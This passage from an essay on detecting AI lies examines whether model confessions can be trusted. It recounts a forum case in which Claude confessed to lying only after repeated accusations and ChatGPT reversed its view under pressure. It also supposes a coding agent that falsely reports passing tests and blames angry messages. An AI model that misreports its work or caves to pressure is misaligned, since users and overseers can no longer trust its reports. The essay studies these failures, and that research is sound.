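Models sometimes confess to lies they didn't tell. To train their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues asked models whether they had lied in the previous message, and had to discard cases where a model said yes after answering honestly. In their survey of earlier work, they also found unreliable self-knowledge in Llama 3.3 70B, a model that many other researchers had used for lie-detection experiments.

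*Claude admitted lying to me*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, illustrates how an accusation can shape a confession. A user had caught the chatbot Claude giving a share price of $21.71 when the shares were trading at about $13.50. Claude said it could not reliably get real-time prices. When the user asked it to check, it searched the web and found a price of $13.40.

The user then told Claude that its earlier statement had not been honest. Claude agreed and said it had been covering for a mistake. When the user pressed further, Claude said more cautiously that it could not tell whether it had been protecting itself: "I genuinely don't know." After another accusation, it wrote, "I lied," and said it had known all along that it could get the prices. Claude had not looked anything up between these last two replies, so its only new information was that the user was still dissatisfied.

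The user next asked ChatGPT for an opinion, and it also changed its position under pressure. It first suggested that Claude's confession might be the biggest fabrication in the exchange. After the user objected, it wrote that calling Claude's excuse a lie was reasonable.

The exchange is one user's copy of a conversation, so it cannot show how often this happens. It also doesn't clear Claude, because Claude made its claim about real-time prices before anyone mentioned dishonesty, and the successful search cast doubt on that claim. The search is better evidence against the claim than the confession, which adds very little because a chatbot that gives in to persistent accusation might have written it whether or not it was true.

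Repeatedly accusing a model of lying resembles the cueing that Terrace found in the ape recordings, because the accuser tells the model which answer is expected and stops only after getting it. Researchers could measure the effect by accusing a model of lying about answers they know to be honest. If it confessed to 40% of those and to 50% of its actual lies, a confession would be only 1.25 times as likely after a lie as after an honest answer. A single neutral question should cue the model less, and users can ask the same question about a few answers they know to be true, to see whether the model confesses to those as well.

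### Pressure in the prompt and the feeling of stress

An AI that blames pressure may be claiming that something in the prompt changed its output or that it felt stressed. Researchers can currently test only the first claim.

Developers can test the effect of a prompt without the model's cooperation. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, then says the user's angry messages made it panic. Its developers could restore the project to its state just before the report and run the agent many times, with and without the angry messages. If the messages raised the rate of false reports from 5% of runs to 20%, about 75 runs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used for the experiment proposed earlier. They should also try polite messages of equal length and urgency, since the agent might be reacting to urgency rather than anger.

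The same procedure works for an error excuse, such as the missing documentation in the Replit case. In both cases the evidence comes from changing the supposed cause, so it doesn't depend on whether the model could have identified the cause.

A positive result would still not show that the agent had felt anything. Angry messages can change a model's output because the human writing it learned from contains many frightened, defensive or dishonest replies to angry people. The same writing contains many people blaming their actions on panic, which is enough to explain the excuse. Interrogators can at least observe stress in a human suspect, and Smith and colleagues note that interrogation works, so far as it does, partly because people are more likely to be stressed when they lie. We don't yet know whether lying has a comparable and consistent sign inside a language model, and the poor results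 on trained lies are not encouraging.

Proof that pressure changed the answer would not necessarily excuse the AI either. Ren and colleagues count a model as lying if it gives the true answer when nothing is at stake and a false one under pressure. Suppose the coding agent reported its test results correctly in calm conditions and falsely after angry messages. Its excuse would be accurate about the influence of the messages, but the calm runs would show that it could read the results correctly, which makes an honest error less likely.
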